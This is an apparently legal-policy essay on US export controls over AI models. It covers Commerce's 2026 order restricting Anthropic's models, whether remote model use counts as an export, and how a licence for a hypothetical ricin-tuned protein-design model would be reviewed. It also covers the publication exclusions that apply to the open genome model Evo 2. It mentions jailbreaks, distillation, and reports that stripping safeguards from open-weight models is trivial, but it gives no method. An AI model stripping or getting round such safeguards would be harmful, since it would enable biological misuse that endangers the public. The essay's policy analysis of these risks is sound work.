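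Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of section 1758, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The expert presumably meant the power to impose interim controls, since BIS had already made dozens of listings under section 1758.

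This ground suits a worldwide order because it is not limited to particular countries. However, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed section 1758's process for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Commerce can reasonably argue that an interim control is meant to come before a full rule. It is less clear that Commerce can treat one company's product as an emerging technology without going through the process.

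The second ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a military-intelligence user will get it. The section covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other countries. Lutnick wrote that he feared such users might deploy Anthropic's models.

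The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis. But a worldwide ban goes far beyond what the fear justifies. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic needed a licence even to let a nurse in Canada check her spreadsheet with Fable 5, though Canada is not on section 744.22's list of countries. Commerce could argue that anyone might pass the technology on to China, but then the list would hardly matter. A narrower letter would have been easier to defend. Semafor reported that the US government was also concerned about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Section 744.22 seems well suited to such a case.

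The 2025 entry for model weights was still in the regulations in June, but enforcing it would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted, because it did not cover use over the internet.

### Is remote use an export?

Both legal grounds depend on an export or a similar transfer, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as one. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server in the United States. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that access to a capability crosses the border without possession of the technology.

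If the foreign user is in the United States, Commerce has to show a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 rule on definitions, where the agency explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, since it may not reveal the technology inside. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had taken a similar view of cloud services for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS can change its position, but companies have relied on the opinions,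 which were still on its website in 2026.

Commerce could reply that using a model heavily enough does transfer its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is also possible but laborious. The essay argues that since the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access a release. Distillation would in any case be a better reason to restrict customers who send millions of prompts than to restrict everyone.

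Congress has considered giving BIS the power it may lack. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. WilmerHale reports that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. The bill had not become law by mid-November and will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

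BIS then asserted part of that authority anyway, in its November 2026 rule on advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to send such chips abroad if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also applies to data-centre operators who already have the chips. If an operator switches from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the switch itself as a transfer that needs permission. WilmerHale read this as an apparent claim to regulate the service of providing computing power, and question whether the 2018 Act supports all of it.

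The November rule does not settle whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. BIS based its claim on chips that remain under US jurisdiction after export. When a scientist in Paris uses a model on a server in Virginia, no controlled chip or file leaves the country. The rule also lets BIS send new is-informed letters about exports of "specified" items, but those letters still apply only if there is an export.

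Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act and other laws allow (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export. Future orders could also escape review if Commerce withdraws them before a court rules.

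### A letter about biological weapons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 744 Control Policy* explains that section 744.4 of the EAR requires a licence to export items for use in chemical and biological weapons work. The section also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk that someone will use an item for such work.

In some ways this rule would be a better basis for a letter than section 744.22 was in June. It applies to weapons work anywhere in the world, so BIS would not have to extend a list of countries. It also covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS would not have to show that a model falls under 1E001 or any other entry. BIS would still need a reason to think that someone might use the model for weapons work.

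Suppose a Boston company has a protein-design model with unpublished weights, and BIS learns that a foreign institute linked to a weapons programme has asked for a copy. A letter requiring a licence for that institute would be an ordinary use of the power. The company's own records might also provide evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* mentions that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. If the Boston company noticed similar use, BIS could name those users in a letter.

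Test results would be a weaker basis. If CAISI found that the model could redesign a listed toxin to get past DNA suppliers' screening, BIS would know the model was dangerous, but not that any particular customer planned to misuse it. To restrict every foreign user, BIS would have to argue that the ability alone creates an unacceptable risk. That argument would be more plausible for a model that could do something no open model could.

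A jailbreak of Fable 5's biology safeguards would be the closest parallel to the June case. A protein-design model has no such safeguards to bypass, so BIS might instead cite poor checks on who uses it, or how easily someone with the weights could fine-tune it.

The Boston company might offer its model over the internet, share copies of the weights, or do both. The table shows whether BIS could use a letter to require a licence in each case.

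| Recipient | Use over the internet | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder in the United States | No | No |
| Other foreign person in the United States | Doubtful | Probably, if weights count as technology or source code |
| Laboratory abroad | Doubtful | Yes |
| Weapons programme abroad | Yes, as "support" under section 744.6 | Yes |

A letter would be most useful for controlling model weights. Emailing them to a laboratory in Brazil is plainly an export, so there is no need to argue about what counts as a "release". BIS could use the letter to stop the transfer even if the model would otherwise need no licence. But BIS could not use it to recall copies already abroad, and any weights the company had already published would generally be outside the EAR.

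For a model on the company's own servers, section 744.4 has the same weakness as the grounds that Lutnick cited. BIS might avoid this problem by treating some outputs as technology, or by using section 744.6, which bans US persons from supporting weapons work. BIS clarified in its 2021 rule that this kind of restriction applies even when the items are not subject to the EAR. Running a protein model for a known weapons programme would therefore be a service to that programme even if nothing was exported. BIS can also send is-informed letters under section 744.6, but the section is about support for weapons work, so it would not justify cutting off thousands of ordinary foreign scientists.

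A letter covering a biological model might also let Americans keep their access. Anthropic had to shut Fable 5 down for everyone because it could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality in an evening. A company with 200 registered laboratories as customers could probably do so within days. That would make the letter less disruptive, but a malicious user in the United States could still use the model.

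### The letter as a form of review

The June order was fast and binding. BIS took eleven months to list synthesiser software after proposing to do so, but Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. The order also gave the government a strong position in the talks that followed. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for government testing, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

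On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. The testing is voluntary in law, but a company that refuses it therefore risks a letter. Axios reported that the order's formal assessment process concerns cyber capabilities, so developers of specialised biological models may not have a clear path to follow.

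The weakness of this approach is that the restriction came first, and the reported letters did not require the government to test anything. Anthropic could send engineers to Washington and negotiate almost daily, but a university spin-off with six employees might stop offering its model abroad, and BIS would never learn whether the model was dangerous.

The government's silence also left other developers unable to tell whether their own models might face a similar order. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, without making clear what had been wrong or what had fixed it. Outsiders could not rule out political motives either. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled it out.

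Some secrecy would be reasonable in biology, because explaining exactly how a model had redesigned a toxin could help someone else do the same. But BIS could publish the type of task it was worried about and the level of performance it considered too high. In an article on Mondaq, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use the temporary 0Y521 series, which it once used for geospatial software, to set technical limits that all developers could see.

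Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for biological weapons and three other risks. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. BIS could move closer to such a process without new legislation by giving each letter an expiry date. A letter about a biological model might last 60 days, long enough for CAISI to test the model, and then lapse unless BIS published its criteria and a short finding.

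## A licence application for a biological model: who would review it

The Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter on its own, but when a company applies for a licence, officials from other departments can also review the application. Suppose a company in San Diego has tuned a protein-design model on its unpublished measurements of ricin. The measurements show which changes to the toxin leave it active, and the company uses the model to look for antibodies that would still work against altered versions. It wants to send the model's weights to a university laboratory in Canada, a vaccine institute in India and a hospital laboratory in China.

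### Classification and referral

The company starts by asking BIS to classify the weights. Under Part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, BIS answers such requests within 14 days. In that time it would have to decide whether the tuned weights are technology "peculiarly responsible" for developing or producing ricin, a question about both biology and machine learning.

If BIS classifies the weights under 1E001, the company needs a licence to send them to any of the three laboratories, because of the special rules on ricin. If BIS decides that 1E001 does not cover them, the company can probably send them to all three, and no other department will review the model.

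If BIS decides that 1E001 applies, the company would do well to apply separately for each laboratory, so that a disagreement about China doesn't delay the Canadian licence. BIS has nine days to check each application. It considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved and any intelligence about them. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

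Each of these departments has the right to review any application, though it can tell BIS not to send it certain types. Part 750 lists each department's main concerns. Energy's is nuclear weapons, while Defense's include national security, regional stability and encryption. Biological weapons are a general concern of all three departments but aren't on any one department's list. In practice, the State Department chairs an interagency group called the Shield, which reviews applications involving chemical and biological controls.

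A department that needs more information must ask for it within 10 days of the referral, and the time the company takes to answer doesn't count towards the deadline. This is probably the best opportunity in the process for someone to examine the model. If its officials know enough about such models, State could ask, for example, how often the model's designs for altered ricin keep the toxin's activity, and whether DNA suppliers' screening would catch them.

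The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a legal basis in both the statute and the regulations. If a department doesn't reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. A department with no biologist available could therefore let the application through by default.

### Appeals and the missing health department

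Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), sets out what happens when the departments disagree. If Defense wants to refuse the Chinese application and State wants to approve it, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair listens to the departments and then decides alone. Any department that loses can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President.

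| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
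| Time to appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet members, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Any dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The order requires the government to resolve every application or refer it to the President within 90 days, the combined length of the review stages. Several kinds of delay don't count toward that limit, including checks on the recipient, consultations with other governments and any delay the applicant agrees to. The order gives the company no right to sue if officials miss a deadline.

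Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have a vote on both the assistant secretaries' committee and the cabinet board. The order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which has since become part of the State Department. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without a vote. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has no standing seat at any level.

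The health department can still take part in some cases. Commerce can refer an application to it, and each committee can invite it when a matter of interest comes up. Under the order, the Commerce Secretary must also send a licensing question to the cabinet board if the head of any interested department asks. But the health secretary would have to know about the application to ask, and still couldn't vote on it. The 2018 Act did not give the department a fixed role either. According to the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* (2023), the President relies on Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads "as appropriate".

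### What a licence could require

If the departments support the Canadian and Indian applications, they will probably want conditions on the licences. A licence covers only the item, use and parties that the application describes. But when BIS lets a company release technology to a foreign laboratory, the licence normally also covers the laboratory's permanent foreign employees. A Chinese scientist on the Canadian laboratory's staff could therefore receive weights that BIS had refused to license for export to China. BIS could prevent this by limiting access to named users.

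BIS might also, for example, require each laboratory to keep the weights on one secure computer, log every use, and ask permission before sharing the weights or fine-tuning them on other toxins. The logs would help only if someone read them and could recognise, say, that a project needing a few dozen ricin variants had no reason to generate 50,000.

BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and a licence is void from the start if the company concealed a material fact to get it. The company therefore has good reason to disclose any worrying test results. But if BIS revokes the licence after the Indian institute has downloaded the weights, BIS has to rely on the institute to delete them.

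The Chinese application is harder to decide. American officials might want to check the hospital laboratory first, and if the Chinese authorities blocked this, BIS would take that into account. If BIS intends to refuse, it must warn the company and explain what changes, if any, would lead BIS to reconsider. The company then has 20 days to respond. It could offer to keep the weights in San Diego and send the hospital only selected antibody designs, which are less likely to need a licence than designs for altered ricin.

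### BIS's biological staff

BIS has people who work on biology. In their presentation on biological controls, Curtin and colleagues describe three divisions, each directed by one of them. The Chemical and Biological Controls Division would be the natural place for the ricin applications, since it handles the pathogen and toxin entries. The Emerging Technology Division looks for new technologies that may need controls under section 1758.

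The Treaty Compliance Division works mostly on chemistry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it collects about 600 declarations and reports a year from roughly 530 companies and manages international inspections of American plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no binding system of declarations or inspections, so the division's biological work is lighter and includes gathering information about vaccine plants and research centres.

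Two of the three directors have doctorates, and BIS names Dr Lauren Reynolds in the Chemical and Biological Controls Division as its contact for questions about pathogens and toxins. BIS therefore has some expertise in biology, but these credentials don't show whether anyone there has trained or tested a biological AI model. A protein-design model could also need review by three separate offices, because BIS's October 2024 organisation chart places biology, emerging technology and information technology in different ones.

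The licensing staff have not grown with their workload. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licences, had 218 positions in fiscal 2024, one more than in 2013. Over the same period BIS as a whole grew by 182 positions to 585, mostly in enforcement and a new office for information technology supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*. The analysis also found turnover of nearly 20 per cent among staff who write rules and handle licences, but neither Bloomberg's figures nor the GAO's show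 how many staff were biologists.

Licensing has also slowed. BIS paused new applications in February 2025 for a policy review, then lifted and reimposed the pause several times, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). In a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20 per cent below its annual average for 2019 to 2023. Warren is a Democratic critic of the administration, but her count of applications comes from BIS's own annual report. She also asked whether the Operating Committee and the assistant secretaries' committee were still meeting regularly.

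Exporters describe similar problems. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports on a survey of technology companies from January to March 2026. More than half of respondents had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, and several had hired law firms to get information about their applications that BIS used to share routinely. The survey covered technology exporters in general, so it doesn't show how long a biological application takes. But if BIS cannot process applications for familiar products quickly, it will probably be slower with a model that raises new scientific questions.

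### The advisory committees

Technical advisory committees, whose unpaid members come mainly from industry, also advise BIS on where to set controls and how to run them. They don't decide individual applications, so they would not rule on the San Diego company's model, but they could help BIS write an entry that covered it.

The committee closest to biology was the Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee. The roster on BIS's page *Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC)* lists 12 members, including Rocco Casagrande, a managing director for health security at Deloitte; James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience; Douglas Friedman, the chief executive of BioMADE; and Jacob Beal, an engineering fellow at RTX BBN Technologies. Most of the others are trade lawyers, compliance managers and machinery engineers.

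The roster gives only job titles, so it doesn't show who understands both biology and machine learning. Diggans probably comes close, because a DNA supplier has to screen orders for sequences that customers may have redesigned with AI.

This committee may no longer be active. An older version of BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* lists six committees and shows that BIS cancelled every meeting planned for October to December 2025, including two of METAC's. The federal shutdown that autumn may explain most of the cancellations. But by November 2026, METAC was no longer on BIS's list, which had only two committees, one for emerging technology and a new one for deregulation, and no upcoming meetings. BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* has "Coming soon" in place of members' names.

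The emerging technology committee looks better suited to AI models from its charter. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), which the department renewed in August, allows up to 50 members and lists biotechnology and AI among the fields they should know, but it doesn't require any one member to know both. Members also need a top-level security clearance to take part fully, which rules out many academics. BIS planned to spend only about $27,500 a year on the committee, including pay for less than a third of one employee's time.

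Outsiders can't easily judge the committee's advice. BIS began restricting the public sessions of its advisory committees in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). BIS's notice for a meeting on 2 June 2026, *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee* (2026), set aside 15 minutes for the public and the rest of the day for a closed session. Some secrecy makes sense when members discuss unannounced controls, but BIS does not appear to publish a current list of members, so a biosecurity researcher can't tell whether anyone on the committee could judge a protein-design model.

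### Turning toxins into a number

The best evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can handle biology is its December 2024 control on peptide synthesisers, machines that build chains of amino acids. BIS explained that newer machines could make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most of the protein toxins listed in 1C351 are longer than that, with an average length of 300, though conotoxins have only 10 to 100. The newer machines were therefore getting closer to making listed toxins from scratch.

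BIS might have set a limit on the length of chain a machine could make. Instead, the entry covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make 1 millimole or more of peptide. A millimole is a fixed number of molecules, so its weight depends on the length of the chain. Taking 110 as the average weight of an amino acid in a protein:

300 amino acids × 110 grams per mole × 0.001 mole = 33 grams

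For a conotoxin of 20 amino acids, the same calculation gives about 2 grams. Real machines produce less, especially for long chains, because they lose some product each time they add an amino acid.

BIS discussed length at some, well, length in justifying the control, but it did not explain there why it chose 1 millimole.

The likely reason for the quantity limit is that it separates production machines from small research ones. It also covers machines that make conotoxins, which a limit of 100 amino acids would have missed. But it covers large machines that can make only short, harmless peptides, and it misses small ones that are run repeatedly.

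An exporter can check the limit easily because BIS defines a machine's scale as the most peptide it can make with the largest reaction vessels that fit it. The manufacturer can work out that amount without making a toxin. BIS expected the control to produce only about 40 applications a year.

BIS took more than two years to arrive at this control. It asked for public comments in September 2022 and received five, then published a proposal in April 2023 and received no comments on it. The Australia Group agreed to the control in 2024. This suggests that BIS can write a sensible biological entry when it has time, foreign partners and a physical feature to measure. A protein-design model has no physical feature comparable to a reaction vessel, and a licensing officer has weeks, not years, to judge it.

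### Who assesses the model

At the House hearing in July 2026, members asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether BIS had done its own analysis before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. He replied that CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for assessing models. S&P Global also reports that he confirmed the letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review and that, in his view, it didn't have to.

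BIS can reasonably rely on CAISI, as a court relies on expert witnesses, but CAISI has no defined place in the licensing procedure. Part 750 does not specify when BIS should consult CAISI, how long CAISI has to answer, or what happens if State or Defense disagrees with its findings. It is also unclear how many of CAISI's staff could assess a protein-design model, since the Anthropic case was about cyberattacks.

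If the San Diego company applies for a licence, the Shield can question BIS's view of the model. But BIS can also restrict the model by letter without formal approval from State, Defense or Energy, which makes it less likely that anyone will catch a mistake about the biology before the restriction takes effect.

### Ways to supply the expertise

The quickest remedy would be for BIS to ask CAISI for a standard set of tests and have applicants submit the results with their applications. The San Diego company could run the tests before applying, so the tests wouldn't use up any of the 90 days. CAISI could repeat a few to check that the company had reported honestly. This would work best if CAISI hired biologists or borrowed them from other agencies.

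The Energy Department may be able to help without any change to the order, because it already reviews applications and votes on appeals. Its national laboratories could examine the model while the department prepares its recommendation. But the department would have to treat biological models as part of its job, and Part 750 describes its main concern as nuclear.

BIS could also refer every application for a biological model to the health department, whose scientists could judge whether the company's antibody project is plausible and whether the Indian institute needs the full weights. These scientists might know less about machine learning, but CAISI's testers could cover that. The Commerce Secretary can already make such referrals, but a new Secretary could stop them. Giving the department a permanent seat with a vote would be more secure, but would probably require the President to amend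 the 1995 order.

The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in April, would strengthen the advisory committees. It would require separate committees on biotechnology, weapons of mass destruction, and computing, including AI. National security experts, industry specialists and academics would each fill a third of the seats, and BIS would have to publish the members' names. These committees could help BIS define which biological models to control. Because the bill would put biology and AI in separate committees, BIS would need a joint subcommittee or members who know both subjects.

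The bill would also send licence applications that result from an is-informed letter through the ordinary interagency process, where State, Defense and Energy could examine the model. The bill would not require BIS to consult them before sending the letter, so it would not have stopped Commerce from restricting Anthropic's models without their agreement.

None of these changes would help much if BIS got the classification wrong. If BIS decided that the ricin-tuned weights fell outside 1E001, the company would have no reason to apply for a licence, and the other departments would have nothing to review. BIS should therefore bring in CAISI and the health department before it classifies a biological model. Fourteen days is too short for thorough tests, but it is probably long enough for a biologist and a machine-learning specialist to read the company's results and tell BIS what is missing.

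## Evo 2 and the exclusion for published software

The San Diego company wanted to send its weights to three named laboratories, so officials could look at each recipient. Many developers of biological models instead let anyone download them. A prominent example is Evo 2, a genome model built by the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, with partners including the chipmaker Nvidia and Stanford University. The EAR exclude almost all published software, so BIS cannot require a licence for Evo 2 today. BIS probably could not have required one before Arc published the model either.

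### What Arc released

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA. This has medical uses, because a mutation that makes a sequence look very unlikely is often harmful. Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, describes a study of APOE, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, in which the model's scores reflected how much each variant might add to a person's risk.

To get Evo 2 to design its phages, Arc's researchers trained it further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes. They tested 285 designs in the laboratory. The 16 that worked stopped the intended bacteria from growing without affecting unrelated strains.

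The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025 with a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, and called it the largest fully open biological AI model to date. *Nature* published the paper a year later. The weights, code and training data are all online. Arc's *evo2_7b* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers one of the smaller versions as a 13.8-gigabyte file. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and share the weights. By March 2026 Arc had counted more than 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 100,000 from Hugging Face. People had also downloaded the training data more than 48,000 times.

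Arc left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data for safety, and it reports that its testers got "effectively random" results when they tried to generate proteins from dangerous viruses. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that the protection from such filtering may not last once a model's weights are public, because users can train the model further.

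Arc Institute now lists a version of Evo 2 with 20 billion parameters, between the original two in size. Evo 2 is also no longer Arc's only open model, since Arc has worked with Nvidia on CodonFM, a family of open-source models of how cells encode proteins.

### The two exclusions

Two sections of the EAR protect open science. Section 734.7 covers published technology and software, and section 734.8 covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Both sections apply to technology and software, so it doesn't matter here whether model weights are one or the other.

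Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is selling it through a subscription open to anyone. The section also covers an author who sends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers and other researchers doing fundamental research, including foreign ones, if the author intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. BIS has made exceptions to § 734.7 for some encryption software and for files used to make guns, but none for biology.

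BIS's section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, requires more analysis. A laboratory first has to determine whether its work is fundamental research. The work does not qualify if the laboratory has accepted proprietary or national security restrictions on the results. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to restrict participation in a project by citizenship.

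The laboratory then has to determine whether it intends to publish the particular software. Under 734.8, this depends on whether its researchers are free to publish without restriction, so BIS can look at contracts instead of guessing at intentions. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent or checks that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets. If a sponsor can block the results for other reasons, the exclusion does not apply until that restriction ends.

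The exclusion covers the results of the research but not all of its inputs. If a drug company shared unpublished measurements of a listed virus with Arc, those measurements could still need a licence, even if the finished model did not.

### From training to download

The public could not download Evo 2 while Arc was training it, so section 734.7 did not yet apply, but section 734.8 probably did because Arc seems to have planned to publish the weights. Research groups ordinarily publish genome models, and Arc put the weights online with its first paper. Unless one of its partners had imposed restrictions, the weights were outside the EAR from the start.

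BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* support this reading because they count research intended for publication as fundamental research, whether or not a journal accepts it. BIS could object that intending to publish a paper is not the same as intending to publish the model's weights. That objection would be weak in Arc's case but good for many other models, since a laboratory that describes its model in a journal but keeps the weights to itself can claim the exclusion only for the article.

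If a start-up in Chicago trained a similar model to sell access to it, and did not intend to publish the weights, they would be subject to the EAR throughout training. The start-up would currently rarely need a licence, because the control list has no entry for genome models. But BIS could send it an is-informed letter or add an entry that covered its model. BIS could not restrict Arc in either way without first changing the exclusion for published software.

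The two developers are also in different positions when sharing weights early. Arc could have sent Evo 2 to a co-author in Zurich or Beijing a month before release, because section 734.8 already excluded it. The pre-publication part of section 734.7 might have covered the transfer too, since it extends to "some other representation of knowledge", though BIS does not mention weights there. The start-up would have to check the destination and the recipient. The exclusions would not protect either developer if it knowingly helped a weapons programme, because section 744.6 still applies.

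British guidance is stricter about early sharing. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), a guide from an association of university export control staff, warns that intending to publish controlled data does not put it in the public domain, and that sending it abroad before publication may break the law. The American rule is therefore a choice that BIS could reconsider.

Evo 2 moved from one exclusion to the other on the day of upload, so BIS's authority over it did not change. The start-up's position would be less certain if it gave up on sales and posted its weights. In an older set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), BIS says a scientist needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". If the same reasoning applies to weights,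 the start-up needs no licence to post them, and it could even escape an is-informed letter by publishing the model that the letter restricted.

BIS would surely resist that conclusion. The current 734.7 covers software that "has been made available", and BIS could argue that the weights were still unpublished, and so still controlled, when the start-up sent them to a server that foreigners could reach. But this argument would turn the first publication of any unpublished software outside fundamental research into a possible export violation.

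After the upload, BIS has very little left to control. Other groups can host their own copies, so Evo 2 would remain available if Arc deleted its files. OneScience's copy, *evo2*, was still online in August 2026. Users have also adapted the model. One team distilled it into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the computing time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500.

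Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint for the largest chatbots but a poor one for biology, since the 7-billion-parameter versions of Evo 2 can run on older chips than the bigger versions need. Private improvements are a more promising chokepoint. If a company trains Evo 2 further on its own unpublished data and keeps the result private, BIS has jurisdiction over the new weights because they are unpublished.

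### The time before publication

BIS's best opportunity to review a model comes before the developer publishes it, while there are few copies and the developer knows who has them. But BIS can't use that opportunity for most academic models, because their developers already intend to publish them. It can mainly review models from companies that plan to keep their weights private, and from researchers who have accepted restrictions or changed their minds about publishing. BIS may also not know that a model exists, because developers no longer have to report large training runs.

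The rule on changing one's mind about publication has a perverse effect. A laboratory that withholds a model's weights because the model can redesign a toxin makes them subject to the EAR, which would not have applied if the laboratory had released them.

Section 734.8 offers a way to examine a model before release without starting from a licence. Researchers can voluntarily submit work to the US government for review before publication, and they keep the exclusion if they then release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. Arc could therefore have asked CAISI to test Evo 2 and still released it as fundamental research. But this review depends on the developer volunteering. If CAISI advised against release and the developer posted the weights anyway, BIS would again have to argue about the moment of upload.

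Government grants allow a stronger form of review. An agency that funds a model can require researchers to get its approval before publishing, and the exclusion for published software then applies only after they have met that condition. Until then, BIS could treat the weights like any other unpublished software. This would not cover privately funded models, and the funding agency would need someone who could judge what a genome model can do.

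The most direct approach would be for BIS to amend the exclusion so that the weights of certain biological models stayed under the EAR until someone had tested them. The change would apply to academic developers and would mean deciding that some biological models should no longer be open.

### The dispute over open weights

One argument for restricting some weights is that nobody can take them back after release. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, tested several open-weight models with her colleagues. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says that their abilities were close to those of the most advanced models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Her description applies to models that can refuse questions, which Evo 2 cannot do, so it is only indirect evidence about genome models. A malicious user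 of Evo 2 would have to restore missing knowledge, which takes suitable data and more skill than switching off a refusal.

Guerra also gives reasons to be cautious about restrictions. Open models support research and let people work without depending on another company. Getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, since the attacker still has to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. If those later steps are the hard ones, screening DNA orders may prevent more harm than restricting weights. But a better design might make some of those steps easier, and Guerra acknowledges that it is very hard to test the risk from end to end.

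Opponents of restriction also argue that it would fail. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open-source models would be porous. Another, from August 2026, argues that shutting down American open models would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese ones. This is a serious objection to broad controls on chatbots, which many organisations use as a base for their own products. It is weaker against controls on a handful of genome models, unless a foreign developer offers an equally good one.

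The two sides partly agree. In *Tech Policy Press*, a critic of the government's approach calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. The first *Just Security* article opposes export controls but proposes assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release. Both positions require someone to examine a model before its weights are public, which no American agency currently has to do.

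The US government has so far not restricted open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting them at that time and recommended that the government gather evidence in case it needed to act later. The January 2025 control on model weights did not cover open ones.

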